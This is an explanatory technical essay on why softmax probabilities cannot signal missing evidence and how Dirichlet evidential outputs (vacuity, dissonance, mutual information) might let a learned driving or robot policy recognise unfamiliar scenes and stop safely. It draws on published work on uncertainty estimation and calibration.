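# Dirichlet evidential outputs and softmax probabilities: how a learned policy can recognise missing evidence and stop safely

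## What must a policy know before it can stop safely?

A learned policy is a function that maps what a system observes to the action it takes at each step. Engineers create it by fitting a neural network, a formula with many adjustable weights, to recorded examples or to the results of trial and error. The policy may work well for months before the system encounters a situation unlike any in its training. An evidential network is one proposal for detecting such situations. It outputs the total amount of evidence and how that evidence divides among the available actions. When the total is low, the system can halt, call a person or carry out a manoeuvre its designers prepared.

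A driving policy might choose among four actions: keep lane, brake, go left and go right. Its network takes in a camera frame and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each action. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function then converts the logits into a probability vector of four non-negative numbers that add up to one. For example, logits of 2.64, 1.39, 0 and 0 become probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, and the car keeps its lane.

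The simplex is the set of all probability vectors for a given number of options. For two options it is a line segment, and for three it is a triangle, as shown in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Each corner of the triangle represents certainty about one option, and each point inside represents one way of dividing the probability among the three. For four actions the simplex is a tetrahedron, with equal probabilities (0.25 each) at its centre. The driving policy outputs one point in this tetrahedron for every camera frame.

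### When the scene is unfamiliar

Suppose the training data come from motorways and suburban streets in dry daylight. A new frame from such a street is an in-distribution input, even though the network has never processed that exact image. A flooded underpass at night, with an overturned lorry, is an out-of-distribution input. The network still computes four logits for it, and softmax turns them into a point on the simplex as usual, so the car gets an action.

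Failures of this kind have happened on real roads. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, cites the US National Transportation Safety Board's finding that a self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing away from a crosswalk. Plaut accepts that more varied training data helps but doubts that it can ever be enough, because the world keeps changing and some new situations are ambiguous in ways that old data cannot resolve. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear worktop might one day find a vase in the way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three are compatible with its training data. A human who watched every action could step in, but there are too few people to do this and they are often too slow.

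Plaut proposes that the system should detect when it is in unfamiliar territory, ask for help, and act cautiously until help arrives. The cautious behaviour is a fallback that replaces the policy's proposed action. Plaut says this approach won't address every failure. Some failures were already present in training, but nobody noticed or fixed them, and a detector of unfamiliar scenes can't be expected to detect those.

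### Two coins

Detecting unfamiliarity is hard because a policy can be unsure for two different reasons. For example, suppose one coin has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses, and another has never been tossed. The probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both coins.

The uncertainty about the tested coin is almost all aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the outcome itself. Another ten thousand tosses would not make the next one easier to predict. The untested coin adds epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and would be reduced by relevant data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the purely epistemic example of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure of the answer as of a coin flip, but can look it up in a dictionary.

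The driving policy can face situations like both coins. At one familiar junction, the recorded drivers turned left half the time and right half the time, so equal probabilities for left and right are correct, and either turn is fine. In the flooded underpass, the probabilities might also be equal, but only because the training data contains nothing relevant to the scene. The policy needs caution or more data only in the underpass.

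*Bayesian issues in the 1950s* (Stigler, 2024) recounts a paradox that Karl Popper presented in 1958 for anyone who treats probability as a degree of belief. If the probability of heads is one half before any tosses, and still one half after a million evenly split ones, then we seem to have learned nothing from the million tosses. The statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage wrote to Popper that he saw no paradox, and proposed comparing the probability of two heads in a row before and after the million tosses. After them, it is one quarter. Before them, it is higher, because a first head is evidence that the coin may favour heads. If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, it is one third.

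The gap widens quickly with longer runs. The chance of ten heads in a row is about one in a thousand with the tested coin and one in eleven with the untested one. This matters for a policy because it acts many times a second on nearly the same scene. Its mistakes are likely to come in runs when its probabilities are based on no evidence.

A second-order distribution puts the difference into a form that a network can output. It is a probability distribution over possible probability vectors. For a coin, that means a curve over all the values that the chance of heads might have, from 0 to 1. Stigler's appendix gives the formulas for a coin that starts with a flat curve and then shows *k* heads in *n* tosses:

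mean = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

variance = (k + 1)(n − k + 1) / [(n + 2)²(n + 3)]

| | Tested coin (n = 10,000, k = 5,000) | Untested coin (n = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean chance of heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the curve | 0.005 | 0.289 |
| Mean after one more toss, a head | 0.50005 | 0.667 |

Both curves average to one half, but the average leaves out how spread out each curve is. The spread affects how far new evidence moves the estimate. In the last row, a single head moves the untested coin's estimate from one half to two thirds and barely changes the tested coin's. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl, 2013) holds that being unsure of a probability just means expecting that further information could change it a lot.

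For four actions, the curve becomes a density over the tetrahedron. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which extends these curves from a coin's two outcomes to any number of options.

### Does the second number change any decision?

Pearl argues that second-order probabilities need no special treatment. His example is a coin from a crooked gambler's basement, with an 80 per cent chance of being fair, a 10 per cent chance of landing heads six times in ten, and a 10 per cent chance of landing heads four times in ten. Those probabilities already determine how far the estimate could move, so no extra notation is needed. Pearl also grants that a person who must bet on the next toss would treat the suspect coin exactly like a fair one. By that reasoning, a policy that had to choose among its four actions once, with no other option, would gain nothing from knowing how much evidence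 it had.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman reply that decisions often do not have to be made at once. A system can refuse, wait, or act to find out more. Slowing down at the underpass gives it more camera frames and perhaps a human opinion, which help only if they could change the estimate. At the junction where drivers split evenly, they would change nothing, and waiting would only hold up traffic. As for Pearl's other point, an ordinary trained network contains no list of contingencies to consult. It has one set of weights and produces one probability vector, so somebody has to supply the missing spread by other means.

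The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. If the driving policy receives the car's planned route as an extra input, drivers' choices at a junction where they split evenly are no longer random, since each driver was following a route. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the general point that extra inputs tend to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because fitting the richer model takes more data.

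There is also no agreed measure of ignorance. Variance can be larger when more is known. If a coin is equally likely to be double-headed or double-tailed, the variance of its chance of heads is 1/4, compared with 1/12 for a coin about which nothing is known. Using a flat curve to represent knowing nothing is also disputable. If all side lengths of a cube within some range are equally likely, the possible volumes are not, although someone who doesn't know the length knows just as little about the volume.

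It also matters which evidence counts. The economist John Maynard Keynes separated the probability of a claim from the "weight" of the argument for it, and Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, stresses that weight covers only evidence relevant to the claim. Ten thousand tosses of one coin provide little evidence about another. Similarly, a million motorway frames carry a great deal of weight on a motorway and hardly any in a flooded underpass. One can keep a separate tally for each coin, but a network uses the same parameters for every scene and keeps no tally of the evidence relevant to each.

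### Other ways to estimate epistemic uncertainty

Evidential networks are an alternative to several older methods, which differ mainly in how many forward passes (runs of a network from input to output) they use for each decision.

- A Bayesian neural network replaces the single setting of the weights with a probability distribution over settings and averages the predictions of many draws, at the price of one forward pass per draw and a good deal of approximation in training.
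- An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately from different random starting points, taking their disagreement as the epistemic uncertainty; training and running costs both multiply by the number of members, which is ten in the benchmark that Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, ran.
- Dropout sampling uses one trained network but switches off a different random part of it on each of many forward passes, and measures how much the answers scatter.
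- Density and distance methods measure how close an input lies to the training data, often in one forward pass plus the cost of a density model, though Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, objects that their scores rank inputs sensibly without having a well-founded scale.

An evidential network needs one forward pass and no second model. In a comparison on emotion recognition, *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) reports 30 passes per prediction for dropout, five for an ensemble, and one each for the evidential network and plain softmax.

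Running time has to be measured separately from the number of passes, however. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) timed networks that predict whether a robot arm's next movement is safe while the arm plugs in a USB connector. A single ordinary network took 2.40 milliseconds, dropout 4.21, an ensemble 8.23 and an evidential network 2.60. The arm acts ten times a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds per step, so even the ensemble was fast enough. The time an evidential network saves should matter more with larger networks or faster control. The saving would be useful only if quality did not suffer, and in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark the evidential methods were among the worst at picking out unfamiliar images.

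### Three requirements for a safe stop

The policy's output must first be able to express missing evidence. A single point on the simplex cannot do this, since both coins occupy the same point. A second-order distribution, disagreement within an ensemble, and distance to the training data can all express missing evidence in different ways.

A policy that can output low evidence must still be trained to do so in unfamiliar situations. In the platform game CoinRun, the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learns to reach it about 95 per cent of the time. When researchers move the coin elsewhere, the agent runs past it to the right-hand wall, still jumping gaps and dodging enemies. Plaut and collaborators let such an agent hand control to a mentor whenever a signal of unfamiliarity crossed a threshold, and they compared several signals. An ensemble,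 which can express ignorance, did no better than asking for help at random. A cruder rule, asking when the largest softmax probability was low, did better, though Plaut calls the success of all the methods moderate at best. Plaut guesses that moving a small yellow object is a subtler change than such detectors are usually built to catch.

Finally, the fallback has to be safer than acting. The car could brake, but stopping dead in a fast lane is also dangerous. Rather than rely on halting, Shithil and Liu's robot switches to a separate recovery policy when the predicted risk or the epistemic uncertainty of a proposed movement crosses a threshold. They trained this policy on 200 recordings of a person steering the arm back from near failure. The recovery policy is also learned from finite data, and the scenes that trigger it are the ones where data are most likely to be scarce. Shithil and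 Liu do not guarantee that it prevents every violation.

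## Why can a softmax output not report that it has no evidence?

Softmax is a poor warning of missing evidence for two reasons. First, no softmax output is reserved for "no evidence", so a policy with no evidence produces the same probabilities as one with strong evidence that its options are equally good. Second, training does not teach a network to be uncertain about inputs unlike its training examples. A new output format can provide a way to represent missing evidence, but it does not correct the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

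### Equal logits

For K options with logits z₁ to z_K, softmax gives option i the probability

p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

Dividing by the sum forces the probabilities to add up to one. No probability can be left unassigned, so any that braking loses must go to the other three actions.

Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), which cancels when softmax divides by their sum. The driving policy's logits of 2.64, 1.39, 0 and 0 therefore give the same probabilities as 12.64, 11.39, 10 and 10. *AutoTool* (2025), a paper on how language models choose software tools, also proves the converse, that two sets of logits give the same probabilities only if they differ by a constant. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so softmax discards the logits' common level, although a different output layer could keep it.

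Softmax turns logits of (0, 0, 0, 0) and (8, 8, 8, 8) into the same output, 0.25 for each action. Suppose that at one familiar junction the recorded drivers chose each of the four actions equally often. Engineers usually train the network with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded action. On average, this loss is lowest exactly when the output matches the true probabilities, a standard result cited in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). The correct output at the junction is therefore 0.25 for each action, which any four equal logits produce.

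In the flooded underpass, the softmax output might also be 0.25 for each action, so the rest of the car's software would receive the same four numbers as at the junction. If the software samples an action, the car goes left one time in four. If it picks the most probable action, all four tie, and typical code returns the first action in the list, here keep lane. Engineers could add a rule that stops the car whenever the top probability falls below 0.4, but the car would then stop at the junction too. The same arithmetic applies when a language model uses softmax to choose its next word.

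### Far from the training data

Missing evidence rarely produces equal probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point out that the exponential turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. If one action has a logit of 3 and the other three have logits of 0, the first gets a probability of 0.87. Cross-entropy training computes the loss only on the training examples. The underpass isn't among them, so its logits are whatever the weights fitted to motorways and suburbs produce.

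Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the logits of ReLU networks, a very common type, eventually become extreme as inputs move far from the training data. The proof relies on the structure of these networks, which alternate between weighted sums and a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. For any fixed pattern of zeros, the network is a linear formula. There are finitely many patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own formula.

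1. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α, so that it travels outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot re-enter one that it has left. It eventually runs out of new regions and stays in the last one for good.
2. In that region every logit is a straight-line function of α, with a slope s_k and a constant a_k: z_k = α·s_k + a_k.
3. Unless the largest slopes are exactly equal, one logit grows faster than all the others, and its lead over each of them increases in proportion to α.
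4. The top probability is 1 / [1 + Σ exp(−lead)], where the sum runs over the other options. As the leads grow, every term in the sum shrinks to zero and the probability approaches one.

For example, suppose the four slopes are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the constants are all zero.

| α | Logits | Top probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 25, 15, 5, 0 | 0.99995 |

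The theorem holds for almost every direction, on the mild condition that no region gives two options identical weights. It does not extend to radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues also analysed. The logits of these networks are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from every example, the bumps vanish, so the logits all approach zero and the probabilities become nearly equal. This removes the false confidence, but the output is then the same as for a known tie.

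It is less clear how much this matters for a camera. Pixel values have a maximum, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not apply directly to images. They instead multiplied random noise by an increasing factor until the top probability reached 99.9 per cent. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they clipped the scaled pixels to the valid range, more than 98 per cent of the images still received over 95 per cent confidence.

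Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, object that magnification is a poor model of unfamiliarity. A strange photograph isn't a magnified version of an ordinary one, even though magnification is the obvious way to leave the training data in the usual two-dimensional diagrams. The objection seems right to me for the underpass, which is no brighter than a motorway.

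High confidence can also appear without any magnification. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) trained a small network on upright handwritten digits and then gradually rotated an image of a 1. The network classified it correctly at small angles, but with high softmax probability it classified the image as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees.

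Replacing softmax with a Dirichlet output does not fix this behaviour by itself. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ordinary softmax classifier is already a simplified evidential classifier if exp(z_i) is used as the concentration parameter for option i. The concentration parameters are the K positive numbers that define a Dirichlet distribution. On that reading, the last row of the table above gives the leading action a concentration of about 72 billion, which would mean overwhelming evidence in a scene far from every training example. Sensoy and colleagues' evidential network did become much less certain once the digit had been rotated by about 50 degrees, but they changed the training loss as well as the output, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the Dirichlet output alone.

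### The top probability still ranks errors

*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) lists common complaints about softmax, including that people often mistake its output for model confidence. But softmax probabilities can be inaccurate and still rank cases in a useful order. The simplest stop rule relies on this ranking. The policy acts if the largest softmax probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise falls back.

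Hendrycks and Gimpel made this rule the standard baseline. They scored its ability to detect errors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher top probability than a randomly chosen error. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect ranking gives 100. For errors on three image datasets, the baseline scored 97, 93 and 87 per cent. It also separated familiar from unfamiliar images with scores of 85 to 99 per cent. In one of those tests, a digit classifier gave random noise a mean top probability of 91 per cent. The AUROC was still 90 per cent, because real digits usually received an even higher top probability. The baseline did much worse when the unfamiliar data were close to the training data. It scored 61 per cent for a grammar tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on blogs.

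Pearce and colleagues explain why the baseline works as well as it does. A deep network learns features that distinguish its training classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains few of these features, or contains them in odd combinations, so the logits are closer together and the top probability is lower. They trained networks on each of five image datasets and tested them against the other four. The mean AUROC was 87.7 per cent, and using entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, raised it to 88.4.

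They attribute 4.2 points of the remaining shortfall to the softmax layer and 7.4 points to feature overlap, in which an unfamiliar image produces nearly the same final-layer features as a training image. A Dirichlet output computed from those features would have the same problem. Pretraining on a large image collection nearly eliminated this overlap in their tests.

Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that those datasets contain little real ambiguity. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) describes an experiment on data with a lot of ambiguity, where softmax entropy took arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs and could not separate them from familiar ones. A driving policy trained at evenly split junctions is closer to that case.

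The top-probability baseline remains hard to beat at ranking errors. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared it with 18 other existing scores on 77 altered versions of a large image benchmark, including blurred photographs and drawings. On their main network it came first, with an AUROC of 85.4 per cent. A well-known score based on distance to the training data got 42.3 per cent, worse than guessing. Shin and Kim also point out that because the top probability is a single number, small changes in 767 of the network's 768 feature directions leave it almost unchanged. To address this, they add a measure of how typical an image is of its predicted class. This raised the AUROC by only 0.1 points on that network and by 0.9 on a weaker one, and it cannot catch an image that looks typical of the wrong class.

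AUROC does not use a threshold, but a stop rule needs one, and engineers normally choose it using familiar data. Even if the scores rank cases well, the rule is little help when a change in conditions leaves nearly every case above the threshold. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found this problem in 16 satellite-image models under simulated cloud. At the heaviest cloud level, mean accuracy fell to 0.15, yet the confidence rule still accepted almost every prediction.

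### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that modern networks tend to be overconfident and proposed temperature scaling to correct this. It divides every logit by one positive number T before applying softmax. A T above one makes the probabilities more even. With T = 2, the driving policy's 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 become about 0.48, 0.26, 0.13 and 0.13. Engineers choose T using held-out examples so that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 predictions with 0.8 confidence are correct.

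The method assumes that the held-out examples and later inputs come from the same distribution. It also applies the same T to every frame, so it cannot lower confidence only in the underpass. Equal logits stay equal after division by T. Dividing by T reduces the slopes in Hein and colleagues' proof, but the top probability still approaches one as the input moves away from the data, although the input has to move T times as far to reach the same probability.

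Better calibration also does little to improve the ranking. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) tested temperature scaling on three networks. It consistently improved calibration but barely changed how well the networks ranked correct answers above errors. An ensemble of five networks improved the ranking more, because it can reorder the cases.

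Under changed conditions, even the calibration gain tends to disappear. Lehmann and colleagues found that temperature scaling could not counteract the loss of calibration in their satellite-image models. They cite *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), a large benchmark study in which the method often failed under moderate shifts. Temperature scaling can also make models more confident in their wrong predictions. This happened in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), which fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. The fitted values were below one, which pushes probabilities towards the extremes.

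### Adding a stop option

Another reply is to give the policy a fifth action, "stop", with its own logit. Softmax can then produce clearly different outputs for the evenly split junction, with logits of (8, 8, 8, 8, 0), and the underpass, with logits of (0, 0, 0, 0, 8).

The network still has to learn from suitable examples when to raise the fifth logit, which represents stop. Without those examples, stop has no priority over the other four options. If all five logits are equal, its probability is only 0.2, and far from the training data nothing ensures that its logit grows fastest.

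Hein and colleagues tried to reduce false confidence by training networks to give equal probabilities on noise images, but the effect carried over unevenly to other unfamiliar images. As with a stop class, someone has to choose the training examples. For a network with ten image classes, the mean top probability on noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest possible value. When they adjusted the noise slightly to provoke confidence, it rose to 0.99. A stronger version of the training, which searched for such adjustments, brought that down to 0.11. It also lowered confidence on images of house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26, but confidence on photographs from a different set of object categories stayed at 0.76. A stop class trained on fog and roadworks might likewise work in a snowstorm but fail in a flooded underpass.

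Some methods learn to abstain without a separate collection of strange inputs. SelectiveNet, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes as the first network redesigned for this purpose, learns a selection score alongside its classifications. Deep Gamblers adds an abstention logit. Both train on the ordinary training set, so their examples of when to abstain are mainly familiar cases that are hard to classify. Even on ordinary test data, the extra output may not be the best stop signal. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) compared it with the top softmax probability and found that, for such networks, the softmax probability was often better for choosing which cases to answer.

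## How does a Dirichlet output represent having no evidence, and what does it add to the logits?

A Dirichlet output represents having no evidence by setting every concentration parameter to one, which makes every way of dividing the probability among the options equally likely. A network with this output can give the flooded underpass and the evenly split junction the same probabilities but different amounts of evidence. An ordinary network's logits already contain a similar quantity, their overall level, but softmax discards it. The Dirichlet output adds a zero point that represents no evidence, and evidential training uses a loss that depends on how high or low the level is.

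### The Dirichlet distribution

For a probability vector p₁ to p_K, the Dirichlet density is

density = C × p₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1)

where C is the constant that makes the total probability one. If every concentration parameter α is one, all the exponents are zero and the density is the same everywhere on the simplex. Raising all the parameters equally gathers the density around the centre, and raising just one gathers it near that option's corner. Values below one push the density out to the edges and corners.

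The curves for the two coins were Dirichlet distributions with K = 2. The untested coin has parameters (1, 1), and the coin with 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses has (5,001, 5,001). With S for the sum of the parameters, also known as the Dirichlet strength, each option has

mean m = α / S

variance = m(1 − m) / (S + 1)

The mean depends only on the ratios between the parameters, while the spread shrinks as S grows.

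*Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) explains that each new observation of an option adds one to that option's Dirichlet parameter. If all four parameters are one, a single recorded left turn raises the mean probability of going left from 0.25 to 0.40, but if they are all 25, it raises it to only 0.257.

A neural network has no such tally, so it has to compute evidence from the input. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a digit classifier that learns to treat a large circular stroke as evidence for a zero. If such a network outputs evidence of 24 for an option, this has the same effect on the Dirichlet as 24 observations of that option, but the training data need not contain 24 matching images.

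### Belief and vacuity

Sensoy and colleagues interpreted these numbers using Dempster-Shafer theory, which distributes one unit of belief, called mass, over sets of options. Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, describes the mass on a set as belief that the answer is somewhere in it, with no grounds for narrowing it down. The theory represents complete ignorance by putting all the mass on the set of all options.

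Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed from this theory, has a simpler form for ordinary classification. It keeps a belief mass b for each single option and one uncertainty mass u for the full set, and it matches every such opinion to a Dirichlet distribution. In the standard evidential network, with evidence e_k ≥ 0 for option k, the match is

α_k = e_k + 1

S = α₁ + … + α_K

b_k = e_k / S

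u = K / S

b₁ + … + b_K + u = 1

m_k = α_k / S = b_k + u/K

The last line shows that an option's probability is its belief plus an equal share of the uncertainty mass u, which is not committed to any option and is called the vacuity.

The table below shows made-up outputs from an evidential driving network. The first column is what its designers would want in the underpass.

| | Flooded underpass | Four-way junction | Open road |
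|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 24, 24, 24, 24 | 46, 0, 0, 0 |
| Concentration parameters | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 47, 1, 1, 1 |
| S | 4 | 100 | 50 |
| Belief | 0 each | 0.24 each | 0.92 for keep lane |
| Vacuity u | 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Mean probability | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Standard deviation, keep lane | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

A rule that stops the car when vacuity exceeds 0.5 would stop it only in the underpass. Vacuity is slightly higher on the open road than at the junction because it depends only on the amount of evidence, not on which action the evidence favours.

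Ulmer and colleagues give the example of a small classifier that identifies three species of iris from petal length and width. For a flower with measurements where two species overlap, the evidential network placed its density between those two species. For a flower far from all the training data, the network's density was almost uniform, while an ensemble and dropout sampling still favoured two of the species. Ulmer and colleagues also warn that ordinary training does not reward a Dirichlet network for behaving this way.

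The simpler form of subjective logic cannot assign evidence to a set of options as a whole. Suppose a lorry blocks the lane and exactly one side is clear, but the frame doesn't show which. Dempster-Shafer theory can assign mass to "left or right" as a pair. The standard evidential network has no output for the pair, so it must either split the evidence between left and right, as it would at a junction where both turns are fine, or leave it out.

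### Where zero lies on the scale

How to read a vacuity value depends partly on the prior weight W, the amount of uncommitted mass at the start. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data*, give the general formulas for equal starting probabilities as α_k = e_k + W/K and u = W/S. Evidential networks usually set W = K, as *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) notes, which gives the familiar α_k = e_k + 1.

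Setting W equal to the number of options makes vacuity depend heavily on that number. Evidence of 46 for one of four actions gives a vacuity of 0.08. With 1,000 options, the same evidence gives a vacuity of 0.96 and a mean probability of only 0.04 for the favoured option. A vacuity threshold chosen for one network therefore should not be reused for one with a different number of options. If W stayed at 4, vacuity would be 0.08 in both cases. Hayta and colleagues mention a variant, R-EDL, that makes W adjustable.

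Giving the options equal starting probabilities is another convention. Subjective logic allows unequal base rates, and *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) describes how the uncertainty mass is divided in proportion to them. If drivers keep their lane 85 per cent of the time, a network that used this as its base rate would give "keep lane" a probability of 0.85 with no evidence. Vacuity would still be one, but a car that checked only the top probability would continue into the underpass.

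Vacuity also depends on the function that turns the network's raw outputs into evidence. Sensoy and colleagues suggest ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* gives softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, as an example, and Hofman and colleagues used the exponential in their benchmark. If every raw output is zero, vacuity is 1 with ReLU, 0.59 with softplus and 0.5 with the exponential. With softplus and the exponential, evidence approaches zero as the raw outputs become very negative, but never reaches it.

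### Mutual information and the two meanings of "total"

Vacuity is not the only way to summarise a Dirichlet. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, use information theory to split the uncertainty of a prediction in two. The entropy of a probability vector is H = −Σ m_k ln m_k. The split compares the entropy of the mean vector with the average entropy of the vectors that the Dirichlet describes:

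mutual information = H(mean) − average H

average H = Σ (α_k / S) × [ψ(S + 1) − ψ(α_k + 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. When the parameters are whole numbers, the bracket equals 1/(α_k + 1) + … + 1/S.

In the underpass, the average entropy is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 1.083 nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. At the junction, it is 1/26 + 1/27 + … + 1/100 = 1.371 nats. In both places, the mean probabilities are equal across the four options, so their entropy is ln 4 = 1.386 nats. Subtracting the average entropy from this gives the mutual information, which is 0.303 nats in the underpass and 0.015 at the junction. Ulmer and colleagues interpret mutual information as how much we would learn about the true probabilities from a new label, so it should be high where the network has little evidence.

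"Total uncertainty" has two meanings in this literature. Sensoy and colleagues use it for the state in which u = 1. Malinin and Gales use it for the entropy of the mean, which they divide into data uncertainty (the average entropy) and distributional uncertainty (the mutual information). The junction has the greatest possible total uncertainty by Malinin and Gales's definition, although its vacuity is only 0.04. Hofman and colleagues use the entropy of the mean for total uncertainty and vacuity for epistemic uncertainty. These are on different scales, so subtracting vacuity from the entropy does not give the aleatoric part.

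In the zero-evidence state, the information-theoretic split counts most of the uncertainty as aleatoric. In the underpass, this is 1.083 of the 1.386 nats, or 78 per cent, even though the network has no evidence about how random the right action is. Ulmer and colleagues report a criticism by Hüllermeier that fits this case: at the start of training, a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is also very uncertain, so the split may be inaccurate.

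How well a Dirichlet output detects unfamiliar inputs can depend greatly on how it is summarised. Malinin and Gales trained a Dirichlet network to distinguish handwritten digits from characters in a different collection, using unfamiliar examples in training. They then added heavy noise to the images in both training and testing, which made the digits ambiguous. With the noise, the AUROC for an ordinary network's softmax entropy fell from 98.8 to 58.4 per cent. For the Dirichlet network, mutual information had an AUROC of 22.3 per cent, far worse than guessing, while differential entropy, which measures how flat the density is over the simplex, reached 99.8 per cent.

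### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

At the junction the network has plenty of evidence, but it supports different actions. Subjective logic has a separate measure for this, called dissonance. Zhao and colleagues define it as

dissonance = Σ_k b_k × [Σ_{j≠k} b_j × Bal(j, k)] / [Σ_{j≠k} b_j]

Bal(j, k) = 1 − |b_j − b_k| / (b_j + b_k)

The balance term is one when two options have equal belief and zero when only one of them has any. Each option's belief counts in full toward dissonance when the competing belief equals it, and counts less when the two differ. Dissonance is zero when a single option has all the belief, and is defined as zero when there is no belief at all.

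| Evidence | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 46, 0, 0, 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 72, 24 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| 0, 0, 48, 48 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 24, 24, 24, 24 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

A two-way tie and a four-way tie have the same dissonance, so dissonance does not show how many actions are in contention. Zhao and colleagues prove that vacuity and dissonance add up to at most one. This makes sense because conflict requires belief, and vacuity is the share of the total of one that is not assigned to belief.

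Zhao and colleagues also state that entropy cannot separate missing evidence from conflict, which the equal means above confirm. They say the same of mutual information because it is low in both cases, but that seems too strong. Mutual information is low compared with the entropy, but in the driving example it is still 20 times higher in the underpass than at the junction. In their tests of classifying network nodes on six graph datasets, vacuity was best at detecting unfamiliar nodes and dissonance was best at detecting misclassified ones.

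Researchers disagree somewhat about which kind of uncertainty dissonance measures. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) counts both vacuity and dissonance as epistemic, because more evidence can reduce them. More evidence does reduce dissonance if the conflict comes from a few unrepresentative observations. But at a junction where drivers really split evenly, more recordings of the same kind push dissonance closer to one, and lowering it would require a different kind of information, such as the planned route. So the car can't determine from high dissonance alone whether waiting would help.

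### Softmax as a special case

The driving example makes the Dirichlet output look quite different from softmax, yet Hayta and colleagues count every softmax network as a simplified evidential classifier. Their proof is short:

1. Set α_k = exp(z_k). The exponential is positive for every logit, so these are valid concentration parameters.
2. The Dirichlet mean, which is the classifier's prediction, is α_k / S = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)], which is the softmax formula.

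Malinin and Gales had made the same observation in 2018. The theorem concerns only the form of the output, so it holds however the network was trained.

This reading leaves out the "plus one" of the standard evidential form. Restoring it, by treating exp(z_k) as evidence, gives the following vacuities:

| Logits | Softmax probabilities | Sum of exponentials | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −3, −3, −3 | 0.25 each | 0.2 | 0.95 |
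| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.25 each | 80 | 0.05 |
| 2.64, 1.39, 0, 0 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 | 20 | 0.17 |
| 12.64, 11.39, 10, 10 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 | 441,000 | 0.00001 |

Adding the same constant to every logit can by itself move vacuity across almost its entire range. An engineer could compute this column for any existing classifier without changing the network.

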